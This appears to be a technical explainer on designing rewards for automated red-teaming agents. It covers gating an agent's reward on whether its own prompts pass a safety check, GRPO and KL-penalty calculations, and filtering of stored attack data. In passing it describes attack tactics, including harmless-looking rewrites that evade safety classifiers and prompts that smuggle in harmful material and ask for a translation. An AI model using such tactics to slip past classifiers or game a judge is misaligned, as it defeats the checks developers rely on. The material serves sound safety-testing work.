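# Gating a red-teaming agent's reward on the safety of its own prompts

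## What is a red-teaming agent, and why should its own prompts have to be safe?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, usually before release, to learn how it fails. People at first red-teamed chatbots and image generators by hand, writing prompts and noting which ones made the model produce something offensive, false or dangerous. A red-teaming agent is a model or search program that automates the writing. It produces inputs meant to make another AI system, the target, fail, and uses the result of each attempt to decide what to write next.

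Some designers use a gated reward, which gives the agent nothing if its own prompt fails a text-safety check, however badly the target behaved. The case for gating depends on what the testers are trying to learn. Real attackers follow no such rule, but what the testers want to learn often has little to do with attackers.

### The loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the basic procedure for automating red-teaming in text. They had one language model write half a million questions to open conversations, passed each to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a program trained to recognise offensive text to check the replies. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, drew an offensive reply.

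Most later systems follow the same pattern. The agent writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores how badly the target failed, usually from 0 to 1. Designers use the score to change what the agent does next in one of two ways. They can train the agent, so that its weights shift towards prompts that scored well, or they can leave the weights alone and revise the prompts. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. Its agent stays frozen, and the accumulated scores make some words more likely and others less likely in the next prompt. The target can learn too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, trains an attacker and a population of targets against each other, then uses the attacker's output to harden the company's production models.

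The judge is often a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories such as harmful and harmless. Most classifiers produce a probability, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. For example, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 0.5 on a moderation score to decide whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded.

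A classifier can also check the agent's prompt, where it can make two kinds of error. It can miss an unsafe prompt by labeling it safe (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by labeling a safe prompt unsafe (a false positive). Lowering the probability threshold at which text counts as unsafe reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train the agent. The agent produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective for red teaming as maximising the average of

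R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the target's answer and R(y) scores how unwanted it is. The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the agent π has drifted from its starting version π_ref. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the prompts readable, because without it the agent can start producing gibberish that happens to score well.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for the same input, compares each one's reward with those of the rest of the group, and makes the better-than-average outputs more likely. When the outputs are a red-teaming agent's prompts, whether a prompt becomes more likely therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the other prompts in its group.

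### What an agent learns when only the answer counts

The reward R(y) depends only on the answer. The KL penalty does depend on the prompt, but it favors prompts that resemble the starting model's writing, whether or not they are harmless. The objective therefore doesn't discourage the agent from asking for harmful output outright, which is the most direct way to get it.

Red-teaming agents do drift toward writing harmful prompts. Perez and colleagues found that the methods best at drawing offensive replies also tended to write offensive questions. Up to 19% of the questions from their agents trained by reinforcement learning were offensive, compared with as little as 2.3% from the untrained model and 36% from paid human adversaries. *ART* (2024), which presents a red-teaming system for text-to-image models, dropped an earlier method, FLIRT, from its comparison because every prompt FLIRT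 produced was harmful. FLIRT is guided by the generated images and, according to *ART*, does not take the prompt into account.

This is only a tendency. When the same researchers trained an agent using Hong and colleagues' code, 231 of its 255 prompts passed four safety detectors, although its objective focused on harmful output and novelty. Perez and colleagues' most effective agent drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it had converged on a single innocuous hypothetical question, and 78% of its prompts contained the same word.

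An ungated agent will not always ask openly for harm, but when it does, the result is of limited use. A developer should want to know if the target complies with an open request, but could find that out with less effort from a plain list of bad requests. Ma and colleagues add that explicit prompts are easy to identify and block, so a filter in front of the target may stop them. Developers also learn almost nothing from open requests about whether someone who types an ordinary sentence could get something horrible back.

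A gate on prompt safety does not solve the separate problem of repetitive prompts. Beutel and colleagues trained one agent on a moderation score plus a penalty for length. It succeeded in 96% of attempts, but its diversity score was 0.02. Prompting an untrained model gave a diversity score of 0.24 and a success rate of 1%. An agent limited to harmless prompts can repeat one of them just as easily, as the hypothetical question in the 2022 study showed.

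### Reasons to restrict the prompt

The plainest reason to require safe prompts comes from image generators. Most people who use them mean no harm, but an ordinary description can still produce a violent or sexual picture. *ART* checked how often this happens without a search for failures. It took 255 captions from a public collection of everyday photographs, kept the 248 that its detectors called safe, and used each to generate five images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, with no safety filter. For 16 of the captions, at least one of the five images set off a detector. The paper attributes this mainly to sensitive detectors, so some of the 16 are probably false alarms. Even so, the result suggests a class of failure that a search through hostile prompts would miss and that input filters are poorly suited to stop, because the text contains nothing objectionable. Chatbots have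 the same weakness to some degree, as Perez and colleagues also recorded offensive replies to innocent questions.

A red-teaming agent that looks for over-refusal, a model's refusal of a harmless request, has to write safe prompts, because a refusal is only a mistake if the request deserved an answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test for over-refusal, contains 250 prompts that are clearly safe but share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, Meta's chat model of that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

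*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an automated search and included the safety condition in its objective. The search looks for the instruction x that maximises log p(r | x, s), where r is the event that the target model refuses and s is the event that the instruction is safe. Without s, the search could simply return a request so harmful that every model rightly refuses it. The program therefore discards any candidate that a safety judge labels unsafe before scoring the rest.

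Such searches are still useful because models now pass most of the handwritten tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult.

The remaining reason is that an agent can earn a reward with a prompt that already contains the harmful material. Suppose the judge scores how harmful the target's answer is, and the agent's prompt includes forbidden material and asks only for a translation. The answer will be harmful and score highly, even though the target has supplied nothing the sender lacked. Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained GPT-Red to get disallowed help out of chatbots, so they added a filter that rejects such attacks. A second filter rejects attacks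 that do not resemble plausible user conversations. An attack that either filter rejects earns a reward of 0.

This last argument requires only that the agent not include the answer in its prompt. GPT-Red's attacks are hostile by design and don't have to be harmless. Someone concerned with deliberate misuse needs this restriction and perhaps no others, but someone studying over-refusal or accidental gore needs prompts that an ordinary person could send in good faith.

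Safe prompts are also more practical to work with, though the literature seldom defends them explicitly on these grounds. Red teaming produces data that people have to store, share with colleagues and train models on, and harmless requests are much easier to handle in all these ways than working instructions for doing harm. Wu and colleagues released 582 of their prompts as a public test and another 3,000, paired with responses, for training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on the training set cut its over-refusals by 29.85% relative to the next-best training data, or by 45.96% with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the model's overall safety held up.

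The benefit is limited because restricting the prompts does not restrict the target's answers. The data that *ART* collected consists of safe prompts and the unsafe images they produced. Someone who wanted to make harmful pictures could reuse a harmless-looking prompt that reliably produces them.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The allowed set is the set of prompts that the designers are willing to have found, stored and trained on. The designers decide where its boundary lies, and the boundary differs between papers even when they all use the words "safe" or "benign". These words can mean that a prompt is harmless in content and intent, that it is harmless on the surface, or that a particular filter accepts it.

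Suppose someone asks a gardening chatbot, "What will kill the ivy on the garden wall?" If the ivy is theirs, the request is harmless in content and intent, but it contains "kill", a verb that also appears in threats. A crude list of forbidden words would block it, while a language model that reads the whole sentence probably would not. If the ivy instead belongs to a neighbour who wants to keep it, the intent is bad, but any verdict based on the wording stays the same because the wording has not changed.

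*ART* defines safe prompts as text without malicious, harmful, illegal or biased information, a standard based on content and intent. The XSTest prompts meet this standard but deliberately fail one based on surface wording. Because the agent that writes the prompt is always trying to make the target fail, "intent" is most sensibly read as the intent of an ordinary person who might send the same words.

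Ma and colleagues use the surface standard: they look for prompts that "appear benign on the text surface" and still produce inappropriate images. They may not apply it strictly, since a few of the examples they show describe gore plainly. A surface standard also lets in prompts disguised to look innocent, which are acceptable to a team looking for gaps in a filter but useless to one studying accidents.

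Acceptance by a filter is the only one of the three that a program can compute, so the reward uses it. It can differ widely from the other two. *ART* ran four detectors on 33 prompts about hate, published by another research group, that had been rewritten from unsafe originals to sound harmless. A detector for sexual content flagged none of them, two detectors for toxic language flagged seven and three, and Llama Guard 2, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged 30. Depending on the filter, all 33 prompts would be allowed, or only three.

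A classifier may also block harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of prompts meant to be harmless but easily refused. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself wrote refusals to a further 6.2%. If the prompts are as harmless as the benchmark intends, a search gated by that classifier would discard about one in six of them.

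A reward function that requires prompts to be "safe" in practice requires only that its safety filter accept them, however the accompanying paper describes benign users. If the filter accepts a prompt that the designer would consider unsafe, the agent still earns its full reward when that prompt makes the target fail.

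## How does a gated reward work, step by step?

A gated reward turns the filter's verdict into a number, 1 or 0, and multiplies the harm score by it:

R(x, y) = g(x) · s(x, y)

Here x is the agent's prompt and y is the target's output. The gate g(x) depends only on the prompt and is 1 if the text-safety check accepts it and 0 otherwise. The graded success score s(x, y) runs from 0, when the target behaved well, to 1, for the worst failure on the judge's scale. The score depends on both the prompt and the output because some failures, such as over-refusal, exist only in relation to a request.

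### Why the score is graded and the gate is not

The score is graded so that training can rank the safe prompts against each other. Suppose two safe prompts would score 0.5 and 0.1, but the judge reports only success or failure, with a threshold of 0.6. Both prompts count as failures, and the agent gets no signal that the first came much closer to success.

Training also stalls when every program in a group passes its tests, because a plain pass-or-fail reward is then the same for all of them. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write programs, avoids this by also grading the quality of the reasoning, but it counts that grade only if the program passes. The grade distinguishes between correct programs, while the tests stop a model from trading correctness for a higher reasoning score.

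The gate converts the classifier's probability that a prompt is safe into 0 or 1, so that a high harm score can't make up for a failed check. Suppose the designers accept only prompts with a probability above 90%. One prompt has a 60% probability of being safe and a harm score of 0.9, and another has 95% and 0.5. Multiplying the harm scores by the probabilities gives rewards of 0.54 and 0.475, so the agent would learn to write the first prompt, which the designers meant to exclude. Multiplying by the gate instead gives 0 and 0.5.

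Some reward designs deliberately prevent any single kind of fault from reducing the reward to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer wasted steps, multiplies the reward by one factor for each kind of poor step and keeps every factor above zero. That makes sense for faults that are tolerable in small amounts. If prompt safety were handled this way, an unsafe prompt would only lower the reward, and a sufficiently harmful answer would make up the difference.

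### Four prompts, worked through

For example, an agent writes four prompts, A to D, in response to the same instruction. The check rejects A and D and accepts B and C.

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward lies above or below the group's average. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use GRPO to train red-teaming agents at Microsoft, and they calculate the advantage as

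advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A negative advantage makes a prompt less likely in future.

The gated rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.15. The differences from the mean are −0.15, 0.35, −0.05 and −0.15. Their squares average 0.0425, so the standard deviation is about 0.206. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the last column of the table.

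| Prompt | Check | Harm score s | Advantage without a gate | Gated reward | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.9 | 1.49 | 0 | −0.73 |
| B | safe | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.70 |
| C | safe | 0.1 | −1.31 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
| D | unsafe | 0.4 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.73 |

Some versions of GRPO compute the standard deviation slightly differently. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size, which would give −0.63, 1.47, −0.21 and −0.63. The signs and order would stay the same.

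Without the gate, training would push the agent hard towards A and hardly at all towards B. With the gate, nearly all the positive reinforcement goes to B. A and D get a reward of zero, which is below the group's average, so their advantages are negative and the agent becomes less likely to write them again.

This holds for any group, as long as the harm score is never negative. The average of the gated rewards can't fall below zero, so a prompt that scored zero can't be above average. The reward will therefore never push training towards a prompt that failed the check, though training may still shift towards unsafe prompts for other reasons.

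Passing the check doesn't guarantee a positive advantage, though. C is safe but still gets a negative advantage because the target barely reacted to it. If all four prompts had scored zero, every advantage would also be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

GRPO also ignores the size of the rewards and keeps only their proportions. If B and C had scored 0.05 and 0.01, the four advantages would be practically the same as before, although the target would have done almost nothing wrong. When most scores are close to zero, small errors by the judge can therefore affect training as strongly as real failures by the target. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with rewards that add up several goals. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so meeting both goals is reinforced no more than meeting one.

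### Subtracting a penalty instead

An alternative to gating is to subtract a penalty for unsafe text from the harm score. Ma and colleagues do this in their search for harmless-looking image prompts. Their score is 0.8 times the harm in the image minus 0.2 times the harm in the text, both measured on a scale from −1 to 1. They put most of the weight on the image to keep the search from becoming too conservative.

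A simplified reward with these weights is 0.8·s − 0.2·u, where u is 1 if the text fails the check and 0 if it passes. Prompt A then scores 0.52, B 0.40, C 0.08 and D 0.12. The unsafe prompt A scores highest, and D, which is also unsafe, scores higher than the safe prompt C.

How large would the penalty have to be to prevent this? Write the reward as a·s − b·u, and compare an unsafe prompt with harm score s₁ to a safe one with harm score s₂. The unsafe prompt gets the higher reward when

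a·s₁ − b > a·s₂, which is the same as s₁ − s₂ > b/a

With a harm weight a of 0.8 and a penalty b of 0.2, b/a is 0.25, so an unsafe prompt earns a higher reward than a safe one if its harm score is more than 0.25 higher. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap can be as large as 1. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the harm weight to stop an unsafe prompt from ever earning more than a safe one, and larger than the harm weight to rule out ties as well. For a harm weight of 0.8, that means a penalty above 0.8, more than four times the 0.2 in the example.

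*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a similar bound for agents that must navigate around forbidden regions. The penalty must be so large that a long detour always earns more total reward than entering a forbidden region once. According to the paper, a smaller penalty often works in practice. This is plausible for prompts too, since few groups will contain both a perfect unsafe attack and a completely useless safe one.

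The bound exists only because the harm score has a maximum. Some judges produce raw scores with no upper limit, and then no fixed penalty is large enough. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) passes raw scores through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The gate needs no such calculation because it adjusts the penalty to each prompt. The gated reward g·s equals s − (1 − g)·s, the harm score minus a penalty of zero for safe prompts and s for unsafe ones. Prompts A and D are unsafe, so they lose their full scores of 0.9 and 0.4.

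Under GRPO, a fixed penalty of any size also has no effect when every prompt in a group fails the check. It lowers each reward and the group average by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantages. Training then encourages whichever unsafe prompt did the most harm, whereas the gate would give them all zero reward.

If the target resists every prompt in the group, a weighted sum still gives safe prompts a higher reward than unsafe ones, so the agent can improve its score by writing something bland. Li and colleagues describe the general problem in their work on stopping language models from giving needlessly long answers. When the task reward and the brevity reward are added, brevity has a fixed weight in the advantage, whether or not the model has done the task. If the two are multiplied instead, brevity's influence grows with the task reward and vanishes when that reward is zero.

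In their experiments, adding a length penalty to the reward made models quickly shorten their answers and get worse at the task, at every penalty weight they tried. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoided this. An 8-billion-parameter chat model trained this way rose from 77.2 to 92.8 on a test of open-ended questions, while its average answer grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens (word fragments). The algebra applies directly to prompt safety, but the experiments are weaker evidence there because the length factor varies smoothly and never drops to zero.

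Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a hard gate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to favor brevity over correctness because brevity was easier. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference to how often answers ran over the limit. When they rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct, accuracy under GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

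That supports using a gate to set a model's priorities, but the accuracy gains were uneven. Accuracy fell by about a percentage point on three of the other four tests. AIME accuracy rose more, from 53.1% to 57.7%, with Liu and colleagues' own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them.

Ma and colleagues use their weighted sum to guide the search and separate rules to decide what to keep. For the open image models, they filter out openly harmful prompts at every round, and they count an attack as successful only if the text passes a moderation filter and the image is harmful. In one test on sexual content, only 54.83% of the full system's prompts passed the filter.

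### Ways to break the gate by accident

An unsafe prompt is guaranteed never to get a positive advantage only if the gate multiplies everything the agent can earn and nothing it multiplies is negative. Adding a term that looks harmless can easily violate both conditions.

Designers often add a bonus for diversity or fluency. If they write the reward as g·s + d, where d is the bonus, the gate has no effect on d. Suppose prompt A, which is unsafe, earns a novelty bonus of 0.6 and the other three prompts earn none. The rewards become 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and A ranks first again.

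Moving the bonus inside the brackets, as g·(s + d), fixes this. The designers then have to decide whether a novel, safe prompt deserves a reward if the target handled it well. If not, they can multiply the bonus by the harm score too. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a product to evaluate red-teaming agents, though not to train them. It multiplies each prompt's toxicity score by its diversity score and counts only prompts that are toxic enough and stay below a limit on gibberish. The paper introduced the limit because earlier evaluations had credited prompts that broke the rule against gibberish.

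The KL penalty normally stays outside the gate as well, so if the agent began by writing mostly unsafe prompts, the penalty will steadily pull it back toward them. This is a reason to start from a model that already writes mostly safe prompts, rather than a reason to put the penalty inside the gate.

Negative scores cause a less obvious failure. If we rescale the same four prompts' harm scores to run from −1 to 1, a scale like the one Ma and colleagues use, they become 0.8, 0, −0.8 and −0.2. After the gate, they are 0, 0, −0.8 and 0. Multiplying by zero has raised D's score from −0.2 to 0, leaving C, which is safe, as the only prompt with a score below 0. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58, so training encourages both unsafe prompts as much as B, the best safe one.

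The same problem occurs in robotics. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks when a robot violates a constraint. Penalties, such as those for using too much power, shrink too, so they are smallest during a violation. The paper fixes this by rewriting every penalty as a positive reward with an upper limit. In red-teaming, a harm score between −1 and 1 can be moved to between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Length or repetition penalties inside the gate need a similar adjustment, because they can push the reward for a weak but safe prompt below zero.

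The gate also fails if the reward includes an ungated copy of the harm score as well as the gated one. If the reward is s + g·s, a safe prompt gets its harm score twice and an unsafe prompt still gets it once, so the gate gives safe prompts a bonus instead of excluding unsafe ones. The four rewards are then 0.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4, and A has an advantage of 0.82 although it failed the check. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this general form, with one ungated harm term plus gated copies.

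The harm score can also enter the total reward ungated during normalisation. If a designer gives GDPO the gate and the harm score as two separate rewards, it adds them instead of multiplying them. With equal weights, prompt A would get about 0.49 before the final rescaling, and the safe prompt C about −0.31. The designer has to multiply the gate and the harm score first and enter the product as a single reward.

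Bullwinkel and colleagues' training system uses GDPO with separate rewards for the agent's prompt and the target's reply. Simple checks set the prompt reward to zero if the agent has started to answer the harmful request itself, but the reward for the target's reply remains in the sum, so the agent can still receive a reward. This is acceptable because their agent is supposed to write hostile prompts, but it would be a mistake in a system meant to produce only safe prompts.

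### Gate, filter or negative reward

Instead of gating the reward when a prompt fails the check, designers can discard the prompt before it reaches the target and leave it out of the training group, or they can give it a negative reward. The table shows the advantages for the four prompts under each approach, with −1 as the negative reward.

| Prompt | Check | Harm score | Gate | Filter | Negative reward |
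|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.9 | −0.73 | none | −0.98 |
| B | safe | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| C | safe | 0.1 | −0.24 | −1.00 | 0.68 |
| D | unsafe | 0.4 | −0.73 | none | −0.98 |

The filter discards A and D, so GRPO compares B only with C. The discarded prompts don't affect training, so the agent gets no direct signal to stop writing prompts like them and may continue indefinitely. If 40% of its prompts pass the filter, the agent has to write ten on average to fill a group of four.

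The distinction matters more for an attacker that learns from its rewards, like GPT-Red's, than for a search without training, like *EVOREFUSE*, where a discarded candidate has no further influence.

Designers can also apply the gate after calculating the advantages. *TACO* (2026), a method for teaching models when to use tools such as a code interpreter, multiplies the advantage by 0 or 1 and proves that this can remove credit but never turn it into punishment. That suits tool use, where designers don't want to punish a correct answer because of one unnecessary step. For prompt safety, it loses much of the gate's benefit. A and D would have advantages of zero, but B would still have only 0.09, because GRPO would have compared it with A's ungated score of 0.9.

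The negative reward discourages unsafe prompts most strongly. It also raises C's advantage from −0.24 to 0.68, which encourages the agent to write safe prompts even when they achieve very little. This may help an agent that rarely passes the check, since it rewards progress towards safe text before any safe attack has worked. The gate can't do this because it gives the same zero reward to an unsafe prompt and to a safe one that had no effect on the target.

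If the negative reward is very large, differences in harm score barely affect the advantages. At −10, B's advantage is 1.04 and C's is 0.96, so the agent learns to pass the check but learns almost nothing about which safe prompts work. Designers who choose a negative reward therefore have to tune its size, much as they would with a subtracted penalty.

One reason to accept that trouble is that a gate withholds the reward for a failed prompt but doesn't penalize it. An agent's average gated reward is the share of its prompts that pass multiplied by the average harm score of those that do. An agent that passes 90% of the time with an average score of 0.2 gets 0.18. Another that passes 40% of the time with an average score of 0.5 gets 0.20, a slightly higher reward, even though most of its prompts are unsafe. Deducting 0.05 for each failure would reverse the order, to 0.175 against 0.17. The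 gate doesn't ensure that most of an agent's prompts are safe, so designers who want to store or share the data should still remove the ones that failed.

When Ma and colleagues test commercial image services, they treat a rejected prompt as a negative signal. Their program makes the words in that prompt less likely to appear again and records that the prompt was too explicit.

The gate and the filter can both save money if the check runs first. If g(x) is 0, the product is 0 whatever the target does, so neither the target nor the judge needs to be called. In the example, that halves the number of calls from four to two. The saving is larger for image generators, which take more computing time per answer. Ma and colleagues generate three images in each round, so skipping one unsafe prompt would avoid generating and judging three images.

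The same shortcut works with a fixed negative reward, because that reward doesn't depend on the harm score. It doesn't work with a weighted sum, which needs the harm score of every prompt, including the unsafe ones. It also doesn't work when the check is the service's own refusal, as in Ma and colleagues' commercial tests, because the tester has to send the prompt to find out whether it passes.

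## When does a gated reward keep attack data inside the allowed set?

A gated reward is enough to keep an agent's prompts inside the allowed set only if the text-safety check makes no mistakes, training finds the best possible agent, and nothing except the reward influences the result. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so designers who need every stored prompt to be safe have to filter prompts as they collect them.

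To see why, assume that the check is perfect, so it accepts every prompt in the allowed set and rejects all others. (Real classifiers make errors, and the results below then apply to whatever set the classifier accepts.)

### Perfect training

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible prompt. Let π(x) be the probability of prompt x and R(x) its average gated reward, since the same prompt can draw different outputs from the target. Without a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

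J(π) = Σ π(x) · R(x)

where the sum covers all prompts up to some maximum length. Unsafe prompts have a reward of zero. Suppose at least one safe prompt has a positive reward, and let R_max be the highest reward of any prompt. If the agent writes unsafe prompts with a total probability of p, they add nothing to the sum. Moving that probability to the best safe prompt would raise J by p · R_max, which is more than zero. An agent that ever writes an unsafe prompt can therefore still improve, so the best policy writes only safe ones.

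The same reasoning gives a limit on how many unsafe prompts a nearly optimal agent can write. Its safe prompts earn at most R_max each, so its average reward J is at most (1 − p) · R_max, and the unsafe fraction p is at most 1 − J/R_max. If the best safe prompt earns 0.5 and the agent averages 0.45, at most 10% of its prompts are unsafe. Designers rarely know R_max, though. If they substitute 1, the highest possible score, the limit rises to 55%.

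The argument fails if no safe prompt makes the target misbehave. Every policy then earns zero, so one that writes only unsafe prompts scores as well as any other. This can happen for only some of the agent's instructions. For example, some safe prompts about sex might make the target misbehave while none about violence do.

Training that maximised the reward perfectly would also produce a poor dataset. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone concentrates all probability on the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures exactly what the designers want. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, saw this in an ungated agent, which wrote almost the same prompt every time despite a KL penalty. The prompt worked in 98.45% of attempts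 on the small Gemma model it had trained against, but never worked on nine of the ten other models tested.

### What the KL penalty leaves behind

A KL penalty works against this collapse by keeping the agent close to its starting version, π_ref. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy becomes

π\*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

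R(x) = β · log(π\*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β · log Z

Substituting this for R(x) in the training objective gives

average of R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on the agent's policy π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest only when π equals π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that the formula was familiar in statistical physics and control theory before researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

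An unsafe prompt has a reward of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it keeps the weight it had in the starting model. Its probability falls only because the normalizing constant Z grows as successful prompts gain weight, and it never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because a policy that gives every option some probability can't collapse onto one, but it is a drawback for designers who want to rule some options out.

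For example, suppose 50% of the starting model's prompts are unsafe, 49% are safe but have no effect on the target, and 1% are safe and earn a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the successful prompts' weight grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, from 0.01 to 1.48. The weights add up to 0.5 + 0.49 + 1.48 = 2.47, so unsafe prompts make up 0.5/2.47, or about 20%. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and about 0.2% of prompts are unsafe.

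| Policy | Unsafe | Safe, no effect | Safe, target fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| β = 0.5 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 2.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 45.0% | 44.1% | 11.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 20.2% | 19.8% | 60.0% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 99.55% |

Unsafe prompts and safe prompts that fail both earn nothing, so their ratio stays at 50 to 49 throughout. The unsafe share falls only because successful prompts become more common, so the size of the drop depends on how much reward those prompts earn. If the developer partly fixes the target and the same prompts now earn 0.25, the optimal policy's unsafe share at β = 0.1 rises from 20% to 45%. If the target resists every safe prompt, the optimal policy is the starting model, and half of its prompts are unsafe.

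A safer starting model reduces the unsafe share in direct proportion. If it writes 5% unsafe prompts instead of 50%, and its success rate stays at 1%, the unsafe share at β = 0.1 is 2%. A negative reward has a much larger effect: giving unsafe prompts −1 instead of 0 would leave about one unsafe prompt in 87,000 at the same β, even with the 50% starting model.

Designers could also keep lowering β, but they would lose variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards are only 0 or 1, then as β approaches 0 the best policy approaches the starting model with failures removed and the relative probabilities of the successes intact. With graded scores, lowering β instead shifts weight toward the higher-scoring prompts. A prompt that earns 0.6 gains about 7 times as much weight as one that earns 0.5 at β = 0.05, and about 22,000 times as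 much at β = 0.01. Even with rewards of 0 and 1, Kruszewski and colleagues argue, a small β makes training optimize reward so aggressively that the model loses diversity, and at β = 0 nothing in the objective preserves it.

These figures describe the best policy, which real training may not reach. Dropping the penalty doesn't remove the starting model's influence, because training has to stop at some point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping early acts as an implicit KL penalty, and that explicit penalties often make little difference by comparison. Language models also can't give any next word a probability of exactly zero, because they compute these probabilities with a softmax.

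### Why a project may want both a gate and a filter

The gate sets an unsafe prompt's reward to zero, but the prompt is excluded only if its probability is also zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The ideal version assigns zero probability to any text with a swear word and scales up the probabilities of all other texts. A program can imitate this version without any training by discarding each unacceptable text and drawing another, which is called rejection sampling.

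A filter applied when attack data is collected keeps every unsafe prompt out of the dataset if its safety check is perfect, however badly the agent has learned. The reward then affects only how often the agent writes prompts worth keeping.

That can change the cost a lot. Suppose a team wants to use the agent in the example to find 1,000 safe prompts that make the target fail. For comparison, suppose also that half of the unsafe prompts would score 0.5 without the gate.

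| Agent | Prompts needed | Unsafe prompts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Trained without a gate, β = 0.1 | about 26,500 | about 25,200 |
| Trained with a gate, β = 0.1 | about 1,670 | about 340 |
| Trained with a gate, β = 0.05 | about 1,004 | about 2 |

The filter would give the team a clean dataset in all four cases, but without the gate, training mostly teaches the agent to write prompts that the filter discards. The counts exclude the prompts written during training, so a team that needs only a few dozen examples may do better by filtering the starting model's output and skipping training.

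Lee and colleagues already keep learning and data collection separate. Their program puts every new prompt into a replay buffer, a store of past attempts used in later training. It copies a prompt into the dataset only if the target's answers are toxic enough and the prompt reads naturally enough. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model on the dataset alone. Neither condition checks whether the prompt itself is safe. Designers could easily add one that does, and the fresh copy would then learn only from safe examples.

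Adding a gate to the reward in their search would be harder. The training formula uses the logarithm of the reward, which is minus infinity when the reward is zero, so designers would have to replace the zero with a small positive number. Because this method trains the agent to write prompts in proportion to their reward, it would still train the agent to write unsafe prompts at some low rate.

### Where rejected prompts end up

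A zero reward doesn't delete a prompt. GRPO needs the rejected text for a while, because the training program has to process a prompt again to make it less likely. Training software also often saves samples for debugging, so the logs can fill up with the prompts that the designers wanted to avoid. To limit this, a team can log only the verdict and score for most rejected prompts, and keep the text of a small sample under restricted access to audit the check.

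Some agents also write drafts. GPT-Red, for example, can try attacks on the target before it submits one. Wallace and colleagues validate the submitted attack and discard the earlier exchanges with the target. If a project added a prompt-safety gate to this setup, the gate would cover only the final prompt, and the team would have to check or delete the drafts separately.

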